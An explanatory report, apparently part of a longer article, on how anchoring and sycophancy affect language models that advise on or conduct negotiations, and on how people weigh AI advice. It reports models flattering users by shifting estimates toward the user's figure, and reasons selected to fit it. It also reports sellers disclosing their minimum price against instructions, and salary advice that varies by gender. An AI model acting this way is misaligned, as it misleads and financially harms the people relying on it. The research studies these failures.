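The February 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec*, the company's guidelines for how its models should behave, says that the assistant shouldn't agree to everything "like a sycophant" and may politely push back when a request conflicts with the user's interests. Anthropic's constitution for Claude also says the model should avoid sycophancy.

A seller may want a valuation of $500,000, but needs an accurate one to set a sensible asking price. Rules against sycophancy prohibit inflating the figure to please the seller, but they don't specify how much a $400,000 bid should lower it. A model can be honest with the seller and still give the bid too much weight.

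Anthropic also measured sycophancy in real conversations in a 2026 study of people who asked Claude for personal guidance, which Willison quotes in *7 posts tagged “sycophancy”*. An automatic classifier found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of these conversations, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. The classifier's criteria included whether Claude was willing to push back and maintain a position when challenged. Such a classifier could miss a valuation distorted by anchoring. Claude might tell a seller that a $400,000 bid is too low, then suggest $420,000 instead of the $450,000 it would have suggested without the bid.

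In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) measured partial movement toward the user's belief in 18 models. They wrote prompts about 349 factual claims, varied how strongly the user seemed to believe each one, and screened out prompts that offered new evidence. Other models then estimated how much confidence each prompt and answer expressed. The score is 100 times the slope of the model's log-odds on the user's, so it resembles an anchoring index for beliefs.

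Among the leading models tested, Claude Fable 5 scored about 0 in conversation and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 28. With a score of 28, if the user's apparent confidence in a claim rises from 20% to 80%, the model's confidence might rise from about 40% to 60%. The scores depend on how the prompts are worded. Every model scored 8 to 22 points higher on prompts written by one model than on those written by another, so a score near zero does not mean the user's opinion never has an effect.

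All the models followed the user more when the prompt gave them a task instead of asking a question. Claude Fable 5's score rose to 19, and the leading models' scores ranged from 17 to 70. Botas and colleagues counted only tasks where a false assumption would matter to the user. A model might therefore be more likely to challenge the $95,000 figure if the job candidate asks whether it is the market rate than if the candidate asks for an email that assumes it is. However, the test measures whether a model accepts a claim, and does not show how much higher a salary the model would recommend if the candidate had assumed $105,000 instead.

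## Opening offers when language models bargain

A model that negotiates for a user receives numbers directly from a counterpart who wants a different outcome and can choose an opening offer purely for its effect. Researchers usually study this by having two models haggle over an item. Higher opening offers go with higher final prices in these experiments, but distorted judgement is only one possible reason.

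### NegotiationArena

Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024), in *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, introduced NegotiationArena, a set of bargaining games for language models. In one game, the seller knows what an object cost to make, the buyer knows the maximum worth paying, and the seller makes the first offer. They ran 100 games between copies of GPT-4, with costs from 20 to 40 units of an invented currency and buyers' limits from 60 to 80. The rank correlation between the first offer and the final price was 0.716, so higher opening offers tended to go with higher final prices.

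The sellers' costs could explain part of this. A seller with a cost of 38 has reason to open higher than one with a cost of 22 and to refuse low prices later. Higher openings would then go with higher final prices even if buyers ignored the openings.

The models also tended to split the difference, so that each new proposal tracked the average of the previous two. Suppose the seller opens at 50 and the buyer counters with 30. Exact splitting would give proposals of 40, 35, 37.5 and 36.25, which close in on

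Final price = (first offer + 2 × counteroffer) ÷ 3 = (50 + 60) ÷ 3 = 36.67

If the buyer's counteroffer stays at 30, each extra unit in the opening offer raises this price by a third of a unit. If someone accepts earlier, it raises the price by between a quarter and half of a unit. As in the salary example, the opening offer affects the price without either side misjudging the object's value.

Splitting the difference can still be a poor strategy. When the buyer's limit was about ten times the seller's cost, GPT-4 countered with more than the seller had asked in 41% of games, compared with 11% normally. Telling the buyer to be self-interested made no significant difference. Bianchi and colleagues suspect that the model treated meeting the seller in the middle as a requirement, even when the seller's price was already a bargain.

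### Sellers told to open high

In *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?*, Takenami, Huang and colleagues (2025) deliberately changed the seller's opening offer. They took 161 items from a dataset of bargaining over classified advertisements and gave the buyer and seller a target price each. Two models negotiated over each item twice, with different randomly assigned personalities, for a total of 322 simulations per condition.

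In the baseline condition, neither side received instructions about anchoring. In a second, the seller was told to use the anchoring effect by opening above its target, but not how far above. In a third, the seller received the same instruction and the buyer was warned about the anchoring effect.

The researchers scored each price by the buyer's utility:

Buyer's utility = (buyer's maximum − price) ÷ (buyer's maximum − buyer's target)

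The researchers set the buyer's maximum price 70% of the way from the buyer's target to the seller's target. They used it only for scoring, and the models never saw it. A utility of 1 means the buyer paid its target, 0 means it paid the maximum, and about −0.43 means it paid the seller's target. The table converts the average utilities back into prices, as percentages where 0% is the buyer's target and 100% is the seller's.

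| Model on both sides | Baseline | Seller opens high | Seller opens high, buyer warned | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.04 (73%) | −0.41 (99%) | −0.35 (95%) | 16% |
| GPT-4 | 0.20 (56%) | −0.34 (94%) | −0.21 (85%) | 24% |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.42 (41%) | −0.21 (85%) | −0.02 (71%) | 30% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.02 (69%) | −0.39 (97%) | −0.19 (83%) | 49% |

When the seller opened high, GPT-4o buyers paid almost exactly the seller's target price. The warning helped all four models, but it reduced GPT-4o's loss by only about a sixth.

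Takenami and colleagues wanted few negotiations to fail, so their prompt allowed buyers to accept a higher price if the item was really good or came with other perks. This may have made the buyers easy to push toward a higher price. A delegate with a firm limit might do better.

The instruction to the seller also changed more than the first number. In one example, the item was an apartment, with targets of $2,550 for the seller and $1,530 for the buyer:

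| | Seller's prices | Buyer's offers | Final price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | $2,550, $2,300, $2,150 | $1,530, $1,900 | $2,150 |
| Seller told to open high | $2,750, $2,650, $2,450 | $1,530, about $1,900 | $2,450 |

The opening price rose by $200 but the final price rose by $300, although the buyer's two offers were practically the same. The buyer accepted the seller's third price in both conversations, and by then the seller had conceded $400 in the baseline but only $300 after the instruction. After the instruction, the seller also said it might include some utilities, which gave the buyer a reason to pay more.

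One example can't show how often this happened, but there is other evidence that a tougher manner by itself gets a negotiator a better deal. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at MIT in which 253 people wrote instructions for negotiating agents, all based on GPT-4o-mini. The agents held about 120,000 negotiations. When they reached a deal, agents with more dominant instructions claimed more of the value and warmer ones claimed less, although warm agents reached deals more often. The competition didn't assign high and low opening offers, so it provides little direct evidence about anchoring. But a seller told to "gain an advantage", as in the experiment by Takenami and colleagues, might get a better price even if its first offer stayed the same.

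### Reasoning models as buyers

Takenami and colleagues also tested two reasoning models as buyers. OpenAI's o1 faced the same GPT-4o seller as the GPT-4o buyer did, and QwQ, which is based on Qwen2.5, faced a Qwen2.5 seller. The table shows how far each buyer's utility fell from its own baseline.

| Buyer | Fall without a warning | Fall with a warning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.38 | 0.32 |
| o1 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
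| Qwen2.5 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| QwQ | 0.26 | 0.00 |

QwQ lost less than Qwen2.5 in both conditions, and with a warning it lost nothing on average. But o1 lost as much as GPT-4o unless it had a warning. The paper's general conclusion that reasoning models are less prone to anchoring therefore fits QwQ better than o1.

The comparison may be slightly unfair to o1. The GPT-4o buyer's price was already 99% of the way to the seller's target, and a seller has little reason to hold out for more than that, so its loss could hardly have been larger. The o1 buyer paid less than GPT-4o in every condition. Its average price was 55% of the way to the seller's target in the baseline, 83% after a high opening, and 69% after a high opening with a warning. Without a warning, however, the seller's new instructions raised o1's price by about as much as GPT-4o's.

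o1 got a lower price than GPT-4o in 35 of 50 pairs of conversations where the seller's opening was the same and the buyer had a warning. When the seller opened at $2,850 for the apartment, GPT-4o settled at $2,400 and o1 at $1,950.

### Two fixed openings

Oh, Aghazada and colleagues (2026), in *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators*, set the opening price themselves, which is a cleaner test. In their benchmark, AgoraBench, the seller of a camera asked for either $550 or $520. In a third version, the buyer made the first offer. These are the average prices for three older Gemini models as buyers, with an anchoring index calculated from the two fixed openings:

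| Buyer | Seller opens at $550 | Seller opens at $520 | Buyer opens | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $444.60 | $432.10 | $422.60 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | $470.20 | $455.40 | $434.70 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | $481.40 | $476.00 | $485.60 | 0.18 |

The final price rose by 18 to 49 cents for each extra dollar in the seller's opening offer, roughly what splitting the difference would produce. Opening first helped the two Pro models, but Flash paid more when it opened than when the seller did, possibly because it opened too high. Flash's differences of about $4 and $10 could also be due to chance, since the comparison is reported without margins of error.

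Some models didn't stick to their own offers. In one negotiation that Oh and colleagues describe, GPT-4o-mini, as the buyer, offered $480, then $475, then $450, and then agreed to $480. People rarely retract an offer and then return to it. A counterpart can't learn much from such offers, except that waiting may get them a better price.

A low opening by a buyer can influence a seller in the same way. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (November 2026) tested a method called TMI on Qwen and DeepSeek models. Compared with the same models using ordinary reasoning, buyers using TMI opened lower by 3.74% of the listing price and paid 1.95% less. For an item listed at $1,000, they would open about $37 lower and save about $20. The reduction in the final price was about 42% as large as the reduction in the opening offer for Qwen, and 84% as large for DeepSeek.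 TMI may also have changed how the buyers bargained after the opening, so these percentages can't be attributed to the opening offer alone.

### Newer models and the problem of correlations

In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) repeated the NegotiationArena experiment with newer models, again running 100 games between copies of the same model. The rank correlation between opening and final price was about 0.78 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.91 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The correlation persisted when they changed the models' temperature, a setting for how random their answers are. For Claude, it rose from 0.71 at the lowest temperature to 0.90 at the highest.

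They concluded that better general reasoning had not removed the anchoring bias. The correlations are weak evidence for this, partly because of how they measured prices. To allow for differences in costs and limits, they converted each price to a position in the bargaining range:

Position = (price − seller's cost) ÷ (buyer's limit − seller's cost)

This conversion can create a correlation by itself. Suppose that every seller opens at 50 and every game ends at 45. With a cost of 20 and a limit of 60, the opening is 0.75 of the way from cost to limit and the final price is 0.625 of the way. With a cost of 40 and a limit of 80, they are at 0.25 and 0.125. Across many games, the two positions would rise and fall together, although the opening price never changed and so can't have influenced anything.

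Ríos and colleagues found that the sellers' opening offers clustered on round numbers, especially 50, whatever the object had cost. With these costs and limits, 50 is also the average midpoint of the bargaining range, so a buyer who settled near such an opening would often have got a fair deal.

Private information can also inflate a correlation. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, the seller couldn't observe the buyer's type. When buyers opened, different types made different proposals, so some of the correlation between first and final quantities may reflect what each type wanted rather than anchoring. Payments followed the opening more closely than quantities did, whatever the buyer's type. When sellers opened, the correlations between opening and final terms were weaker, at 0.164 for quantity and 0.381 for payment.

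*Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that models rely on the first number. Two copies of Qwen3-235B negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery and warranty. The researchers randomly varied how much each side cared about each term. A buyer who cares a lot about price should pay less and concede on other terms.

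In 123 negotiations over sedans, the final price was strongly related to the first price proposed and only weakly related to how important price was to either side. Every sedan had the same permitted prices, so differences in costs or budgets can't explain this. Splitting the difference could, but if negotiators do that regardless of how important price is to them, the opening offer still determines the final price.

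Knowing more about the other side did not help much. When only the seller received a ranked list of the buyer's priorities, the buyer's score rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is a party's ideal deal, and the seller's fell by 0.044. The seller often identified what the buyer wanted in its reasoning, but then tended to grant it without getting anything in return. A template that required a demand with every concession did not make the deals more efficient. The pattern for informed sellers also appeared in DeepSeek-R1.

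### Hardball and agent markets

A scripted counterpart makes a model's mistakes easier to identify. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues built TERMS-Bench in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate* (2026). In this benchmark, a program with fixed rules sets the counterpart's prices, and a language model only puts them into words. They ran 13 models through 1,800 negotiations each. Two thirds of the negotiations had a bargaining range, and the main score is the share of that range the model captured.

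Claude Opus 4.6 captured 69%, Claude Opus 4.7 66%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 64% and GPT-5.5 61%. GPT-4o-mini captured 19%, while a simple program that gave up 30% of its remaining room with every offer captured 39%. Most models did worst against a counterpart that sent pressuring messages and bargained aggressively. That version changed several things at once, so the lower scores can't be attributed to harsh openings alone.

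In the other 600 negotiations, no price suited both sides. The program never accepted a loss, so a deal could happen only if the model broke its own limit. Twelve of the 13 models never made such a deal, and Qwen3.6-Plus did so about once. Recent models can evidently keep to a reservation price stated clearly in their instructions. They lose money under pressure inside the bargaining range, where they have no rule for which price to refuse.

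Every model also captured 0.9 to 6.3 percentage points less when the counterpart's messages gave real clues to its attitude than when they were neutral. Zhang and colleagues report that friendly messages led models to concede too much. The researchers also gave models the exact probabilities of the counterpart's limit, urgency and attitude, calculated from its behaviour so far. This closed only 1% of the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and the benchmark's reference strategy. When told the true values, the model outperformed the reference strategy. Models like this may therefore need to know the counterpart's limit before they stop relying on its offers.

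In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), Claude models traded the belongings of 69 employees without human approval of individual deals. In the version where the goods actually changed hands, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. One seller asked $75 for a broken folding bike, and the buyer offered $55. The seller then proposed to "split the difference" at $65, and the buyer accepted.

Some employees told their agents to bargain aggressively. Their items sold for about $6 more, but these employees had also named asking prices about $26 higher on average. Once Anthropic controlled for the asking price, the instruction had no significant effect. This is consistent with the first number influencing the sale price, though people also ask more for better items. Telling agents to bargain hard as buyers, including one instruction to "lowball at first", did not significantly lower the prices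 people paid.

Developers can also train models to exploit opening offers. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a buyer trained on the results of its negotiations learned to start very low and raise its offers in small steps. In one negotiation, it could pay up to $56 for an item that had cost the seller $23.24. The seller rejected its offer of $25 and asked for $35, and they settled on $30, halfway between the two. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) reports that the most successful sellers opened far above cost and came down gradually, while buyers who conceded quickly gave up the most. Opponents like these can easily exploit a delegate that always meets in the middle.

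Agents in a market may also take the first offer they receive. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose the first proposal every time in some conditions. Even the model that varied its choices most took the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13.3%. The paper calls this anchoring, but the effect depends on the order of the proposals rather than the size of a number. In such a market, a seller may gain more by replying quickly than by choosing its price carefully.

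### How the models compare with people

Existing correlations between first offers and outcomes can't show whether first offers affect language models more than people, because correlations depend on how much the openings, costs and limits vary. The correlations were 0.716 to 0.91 in the NegotiationArena experiments with language models. In people, Petrowsky and colleagues found an average of 0.62, but the figure was 0.93 for participants in Galinsky and Mussweiler's first experiment who received no special instruction. A fair comparison would give models and people the same item, limits and randomly assigned openings.

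Warning people that an anchor may distort their answer usually does not reduce its effect. Takenami and colleagues say their result is consistent with this because high opening offers still worked on most warned buyers. But the warning recovered 16% to 49% of the loss, more than warnings usually achieve with people.

The difference may come from the prompt, which contained both a warning about the seller's tactic and advice for the buyer to focus on its target price, consider a counteroffer close to its ideal price, and ask for reasons. Focusing on a target helped the people in Galinsky and Mussweiler's experiments. Testing the warning without the advice would show which part helped the models.

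Ambitious first offers tend to leave human recipients less satisfied. After each simulated negotiation, Takenami and colleagues had the models fill in a 16-question survey designed for people. GPT-4o buyers paid more after a high opening offer but gave slightly higher scores, such as 5.42 out of 7 for the process, compared with 5.30 otherwise. Llama 3 buyers' scores also rose slightly, while those of the other two models barely changed. In 32 of 50 GPT-4o cases that the researchers read closely, the buyer was more satisfied after paying the higher price.

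The buyer model seems to treat the seller's coming down from a high price as a success. People can react this way too. Students in Korobkin and Guthrie's experiment found a settlement more attractive after a worse first offer. A model's survey answers needn't reflect anything like a feeling, and the scores were unstable. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the finished baseline conversations and asked again, the process score was 5.96 instead of 5.30. But Vaccaro and colleagues found a correlation of 0.54 between people's and models' ratings of their counterparts, so the answers aren't meaningless. Either way, a model's report that a negotiation it conducted for someone went well isn't evidence of a good price.

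**Holding a target.** Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, compared people with four small OpenAI models on the sale of the same house. The asking price was $240,000, the buyer could pay up to $235,000, and the seller would accept $225,000. The people's median price was $230,000, the exact midpoint of the bargaining range. The models' medians were much closer to the seller's minimum:

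| Negotiators | Median price |
|---|---|
| People | $230,000 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 |

Anchoring on the asking price would have pulled the models' prices up, so it doesn't explain this result. Sellers based on three of the models often revealed their minimum early, against their instructions, which made it hard to get more. In other versions, the researchers put one or both sides under time pressure or gave them a better or worse alternative to the deal. People with a strong alternative would normally hold out for a better price, but the models' prices often landed at one end of the range or the other, mostly regardless of which side was stronger. GPT-4.1-nano, for instance, settled at the buyer's maximum of $235,000 in four of six situations, including the one where the buyer was strong and the one where the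 seller was weak.

Shah and colleagues also report an "anchor" for each side, but it comes from a curve fitted to all of a negotiator's offers, so it doesn't measure the influence of the opening offer.

People can also defend themselves against extreme opening offers by walking out. The buyers in the experiment by Takenami and colleagues had instructions that made this unlikely, so it can't show whether models would walk out.

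### What it would take to resist an opening offer

To resist manipulation, a delegate has to learn about the counterpart from its offers without letting the size of those offers set the outcome. A delegate that ignored the offers would lose that information.

Suppose a language model negotiates salary for a job candidate who has a target of $120,000 and a $100,000 offer from another firm. If the model always counters with $145,000 and then settles at the midpoint between the two offers, an opening offer of $95,000 leads to a salary of $120,000. Opening at $85,000 instead lowers the salary to $115,000, which saves the employer $5,000.

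Some of that fall could be justified if low openings usually come from employers who can pay less. With the weight of 0.2 used earlier, an offer $10,000 lower should reduce the estimate of the job's value by $2,000. A delegate that lowered its target by the same amount would aim for $118,000. The other $3,000 of the loss comes from meeting the employer halfway. The candidate's reservation price should stay at $100,000 in either case, because the employer's offer doesn't change what the other firm will pay.

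The delegate could avoid the loss by countering higher when the employer opens lower, but this risks ending the talks. It could also stop treating the midpoint as fair and make further concessions only when the employer makes real ones. An employer that raises its offer from $85,000 to $95,000 gives up nothing if the candidate would never have accepted either amount.

A test of whether the opening offer alone affects the final salary would use a scripted employer that opens at $85,000 or $95,000, chosen at random, and then makes the same later offers in both cases. Only the opening could then explain a difference in salary. Takenami and colleagues changed the seller's instructions, and Oh and colleagues left the seller free to bargain after its fixed opening, so in both experiments later concessions could add to the effect of the first number. If the delegate also knew that the opening was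 random, the opening should make no difference to the salary. The test would have to count failed talks as well, because a delegate that never reached a deal would never show any anchoring.

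## How far users can rely on negotiation advice from models

How far a user can rely on a model's negotiation advice depends on how steady that advice is and on what people do with it.

### Salary advice before any anchor

A model's salary advice can change by thousands of dollars for reasons unrelated to the job, even when nobody has suggested a figure. *Asking an AI for salary negotiation advice is a matter of concern* tested four versions of ChatGPT in June 2024. The prompts asked what a new graduate's opening figure should be for a job at Google in the San Francisco Bay Area. Each version received 98,800 prompts, which varied the graduate's pronouns, degree subject and university, and whether the graduate or the employer was asking.

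When the graduate was asking, GPT-4o recommended more than GPT-4 Turbo, a version released about a month earlier. The average difference is $12,265 in the paper's text but $20,088 in one of its tables. The larger figure is probably right, because it agrees with the paper's other comparisons. At the time, ChatGPT also automatically switched people who had used up their free GPT-4o allowance to GPT-3.5, whose average recommendation was $30,426 lower.

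Other audits varied what the model knew about the user. In *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias*, users stated their sex, ethnicity or migrant status. Of 400 comparisons between groups, 111 showed a significant difference, compared with about 20 expected by chance at the usual threshold. The researchers then combined the traits with the highest average recommendations into one persona and those with the lowest into another. The "male Asian expatriate" got significantly higher figures than the "female Hispanic refugee" in 35 of 40 tests. TNW (2025) reports an extreme case from one of the researchers, in which ChatGPT suggested $280,000 to a woman and $400,000 to a man, but a single pair of answers is weak evidence of the typical gap.

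*Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* used a subtler cue by putting a real conversation between a person and a chatbot before each salary question. The model could then respond to how the person wrote and what they talked about. The recommended salaries differed between groups of users, but only slightly on average.

In a more recent audit from Harvard and MIT, *AI Advice Reinforces Traditional Gender Roles*, Born, Curhan and Bowles (2026) collected 86,000 responses in two studies. In the first, 6,000 open-ended prompts came from a man or a woman with the same job and age, and the men got recommendations $2,408 higher on average. In the second, only the candidate's first name and pronouns indicated gender. All four models recommended more for men, although the size of the gap varied about tenfold.

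The models also suggested different priorities to men and women. In the open-ended study, 80% of mentions of childcare support were in advice to women, and 61% of mentions of stock options were in advice to men. A candidate might notice a low salary figure but is less likely to notice that the advice left out stock options.

Instructions also affect a model's salary estimates. In *Before a Human Reads the Name* (2026), models estimated salaries from matched résumés. Telling a model to act as a senior HR expert raised the average estimate for some models and lowered it for others.

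| What changed | Model | Change in average salary |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o instead of GPT-4 Turbo | ChatGPT | +$20,088 |
| Graduate asking instead of employer | GPT-4o | +$22,357 |
| Male name instead of female | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +$15,915 |
| Male name instead of female | Llama 3.3 70B | +$1,594 |
| Model acting as a senior HR expert | Mistral | −$9,310 |
| Model acting as a senior HR expert | Llama | +$6,960 |
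| Earlier conversation with a user from another group | Llama 3 and Qwen3 | Just over $400 at most |

The jobs differed between studies, so the rows are only roughly comparable. Results also depend on the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed a gap of almost $16,000 between male and female names here, but Heierli and de Spindler found only tiny gender differences when the same model and two others replied to a recruiter. Some of the variation is reasonable, since a graduate should open higher than an employer.

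These audits vary the person, the model or its instructions, but not a number that somebody has supplied, so they don't measure anchoring. They matter here because they show that a model's advice can vary even without an anchor. Suppose the job candidate from earlier sections asks for a valuation and gets $120,000, then mentions the $95,000 offer the next day and gets $112,000. The candidate can't tell from two answers whether the offer lowered the figure or whether the change came from a new model version or something the assistant has since learned about the candidate.

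Removing the anchor doesn't make the advice right. If two versions of the same product recommend figures $20,000 apart to the same graduate before any employer has made an offer, at least one is giving poor advice. It may be wrong about the market or about how boldly to open, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

### How far people move toward advice

Researchers usually measure the influence of advice by asking for an estimate, giving the advice and asking again:

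Weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

A candidate who first thinks of $105,000, hears $120,000 from an adviser and settles on $111,000 has given the advice a weight of 0.4. As with the updating formula earlier, the right weight depends on how accurate the candidate and the adviser each are. If they are equally accurate and their errors are unrelated, it is 0.5.

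People typically move toward advice from another person but rely too much on their own first judgement. *Do People Follow AI Advice?* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 1997 and 2000 that found this pattern, and a recent one that found it with advice from algorithms. In the recent study, the weight people gave a prediction depended only weakly on how informative it was. People may therefore undervalue good advice and still follow bad advice too closely.

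People seem to give advice from language models a similar weight. Liu and Sinchaisri had 69 people make forecasts with different sources of advice. On average, participants gave a personal AI's advice a weight of 0.41 and a human expert's 0.44. When they saw advice from both a personal AI and a company's AI, they put only about a third of the weight on their own forecast. Someone who consults two chat models may likewise feel justified in putting most of the weight on the models' estimates. But if both models have seen the employer's offer, the same number may have distorted both answers.

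Choi and colleagues ran a better-controlled test with 400 employees in South Korea with workplace pensions. Participants divided a hypothetical pension balance among eleven products, with a bonus that depended on performance. Each participant then saw one of two recommendations, chosen at random, and could revise their choices. GPT-4 Turbo had produced an aggressive portfolio and GPT-4o a conservative one from the same product information, so this was another case in which two model versions gave different advice.

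The gap between the two groups' final portfolios was about 37% of the gap between the two recommendations. This figure is in effect an anchoring index, with the recommendations as the anchors. Nearly all of the 81% who revised their portfolios moved toward the recommendation, on average by about half of the suggested change. Participants who saw the aggressive version took more risk, but their expected return for that risk did not detectably improve.

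Half of the participants also received a short explanation of the recommendation, which made no detectable difference to how closely they followed it. However, the explanations were fixed paragraphs, whereas a chat model can tailor its reasons to what the user has said and answer objections.

A model's number can also influence experts. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that pathologists gave an AI system's estimates an average weight of 0.51. In a separate regression analysis, the pathologists' own initial assessments had slightly more influence than the system's estimates. The system's influence was stronger under time pressure, whereas Röseler and colleagues found no such effect in ordinary anchoring tasks. One difference is that an AI estimate is evidence, so a hurried expert may reasonably rely on it more. A weight near 0.5 is a mistake only if the system is less accurate than the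 pathologist.

Advice can also make people answer when they should admit that they don't know. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) found this even when the advice was wrong and participants had an incentive to be accurate. Raising the stakes did not detectably weaken the effect. In a salary negotiation, admitting "I don't know" might mean looking up comparable salaries before replying, and a confident figure from a model could make that seem unnecessary.

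AI advice does not always change people's decisions. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a donation with a language model or another person before deciding. The models shared more facts and justified their recommendations more often, but final donations did not differ between people advised by a model, people advised by a human and people who received no advice. People may already know how much they want to give, or the advisers may have suggested roughly what people would have given anyway, so following the advice would not change the average.

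A salary probably resembles a forecast more than a donation, because there is a market rate that the candidate doesn't know. People give advice about such quantities a weight of roughly 0.4 to 0.5, so good advice can also correct an anchored estimate. In the BIT experiment on the number of births, advice from a model whose answer was roughly right removed most of the anchor's effect.

### False confirmation

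The trouble starts when the user's own number has influenced the advice. Suppose the candidate tells the model, "I was thinking of asking for $105,000." Without that sentence the model would have said $120,000. If it moves 45% of the way toward the candidate's figure, as two small models did with moderately low T-shirt prices, it says

$120,000 − 0.45 × ($120,000 − $105,000) = $113,250

The T-shirt experiment did not test users' own opinions, so the 45% is only an illustration. At that rate, the model's advice is $8,250 above the candidate's $105,000, while its unanchored estimate was $15,000 above. A candidate who gives the advice a weight of 0.4 ends up at $108,300, compared with $111,000 if the prompt had not included the $105,000.

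That $2,700 is a modest loss, but the candidate may also become too confident. Suppose the candidate's estimates and the model's each typically miss by $10,000. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the two typically misses by

$10,000 ÷ √2 ≈ $7,100

Agreement between independent sources is a good reason to feel surer. But if the model repeats the candidate's $105,000, the average of the two figures is still $105,000 and still typically misses by $10,000. The candidate has learned nothing but feels as if someone has checked the figure. This could easily happen if the candidate gets a valuation first and then challenges it with the $105,000, since Claude Haiku 4.5 nearly always gave way when challenged with a plausible T-shirt price.

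Even a perfectly logical user can fall into this trap. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyses what happens when a model picks examples that fit the user's hypothesis, and the user takes them for a fair sample. By Bayes' rule, each example changes the odds on the user's hypothesis like this:

New odds = old odds × (probability of the example if the user is right ÷ its probability if the truth is otherwise)

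Suppose someone is trying to guess the rule behind some number sequences. The true rule allows 50 sequences, but the person suspects a narrower rule that allows only 10 of them. Each of those 10 sequences has a 1 in 10 chance of appearing under the narrow rule and a 1 in 50 chance under the true rule, so seeing one multiplies the odds in favor of the narrow rule by 5. After three of these examples, someone who started at even odds would be more than 99% sure of the wrong rule. A random sequence from the true rule would have an 80% chance of exposing the mistake.

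The study also gave people a task of this kind. A sycophantic model showed them only sequences that were valid under the true rule, so it never told them anything false. They still became strongly committed to their own ideas on little evidence. Other participants saw random sequences and had to deal with cases that didn't fit their ideas.

A model's reasons for a salary can work in the same way. Given the figure $105,000, it might mention the candidate's short experience and the firm's tight budget, both of which are true. A candidate who assumes the model would have mentioned these points anyway will count each as new support for $105,000. But the model might have chosen them because they fit the number, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did with its reasons for a higher T-shirt price. If the number had been $125,000, the model might have mentioned the candidate's rare skills instead.

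The employer's offer can cause a similar problem even if the candidate never suggests a number. The $95,000 offer may have lowered the candidate's estimate before the candidate mentions it to the model. If it also lowers the model's estimate, the two estimates will agree more closely, but partly because they share an error.

None of these experiments follows a salary figure all the way from the user to the model and back into a negotiation. Born and colleagues, for instance, did not test how candidates respond to the advice. The evidence for each step is reasonably good, but the size of the combined effect is unknown.

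### People who negotiate with AI help

*Choose Your Agent* offers the most direct comparison of different kinds of help. In the experiment, 243 participants in groups of three traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each player. Each group played three games in random order, with access to an adviser, a coach or a delegate, all based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. Players could ignore the help on any turn, and their bonus depended on their gains.

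The main measure was each group's gain as a share of the largest gain possible. Groups in an earlier experiment without AI had achieved 53.7%.

| Help available | Share of players who preferred it | Change in the group's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Adviser | 44.0% | +0.6 points |
| Coach | 15.2% | +2.6 points |
| Delegate | 19.3% | +8.4 points |

The other 21.4% of players preferred no AI help. Only the delegate's result reached the usual threshold for significance, and it was no longer significant after correcting for testing three kinds of help. The comparison also depends on the earlier groups being similar to the new ones. So the experiment gives no good evidence that an adviser improves results, and only weak evidence that a delegate does.

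It is also unclear which players benefited from the delegates. In games with a delegate available, players who never used it to make an offer gained slightly more on average than those who did. These players may have received better offers from other people's delegates, but skilled players may also have been more inclined to bargain for themselves.

The best evidence about anchoring is what players did with the suggestions. Of those who asked the adviser for an offer, 70.6% sent it unchanged. With the coach, 30.5% changed their own draft after getting feedback. Players therefore kept the first draft about 70% of the time, whether the model or the player wrote it. Anchoring could explain this, but so could the one-minute limit on each turn, which left little time to edit. The coach may also have approved of many drafts.

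A job candidate could well pass a distorted recommendation on to the employer unchanged. An average weight of 0.4 does not show how many people move part of the way toward the advice and how many copy it.

Yang and Nyarko (2026), in *LLM Information Fiduciaries Improve Negotiation Outcomes*, tested a model that served both sides. They recruited 344 people to negotiate in pairs over the sale of a web domain. In the control group, the pair's agreement was final. In the other group, GPT-4.1 interviewed the buyer and the seller separately after they had agreed, without telling either what the other had said. It then proposed a revised deal, which replaced the original only if both accepted.

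Both sides accepted the proposal in 65 of 75 pairs (87%). People in this group rated their satisfaction with the final agreement at 5.64 out of 7, compared with 4.90 in the control group, and they also thought the deal was fairer. The proposals added terms that most pairs had left out, such as a payment date and who would handle the transfer.

Yang and Nyarko conclude that the model routinely found deals that helped at least one side without hurting the other. The high acceptance rate supports this, but they measured satisfaction, not the value of the deals. Some of the extra satisfaction may have come from the interview itself or from hearing the proposal described as good for both sides, since the control group had no similar conversation.

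The proposed price was the same as the original in 73 of the 75 pairs, and lower in the other two. So if a low first offer had pulled a seller's price down, the model never raised it, though the seller might still have been more satisfied with the deal. An intermediary like this can help people find terms they have overlooked, but they need different help, before the deal, to avoid agreeing to a bad price.

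### What a low number costs

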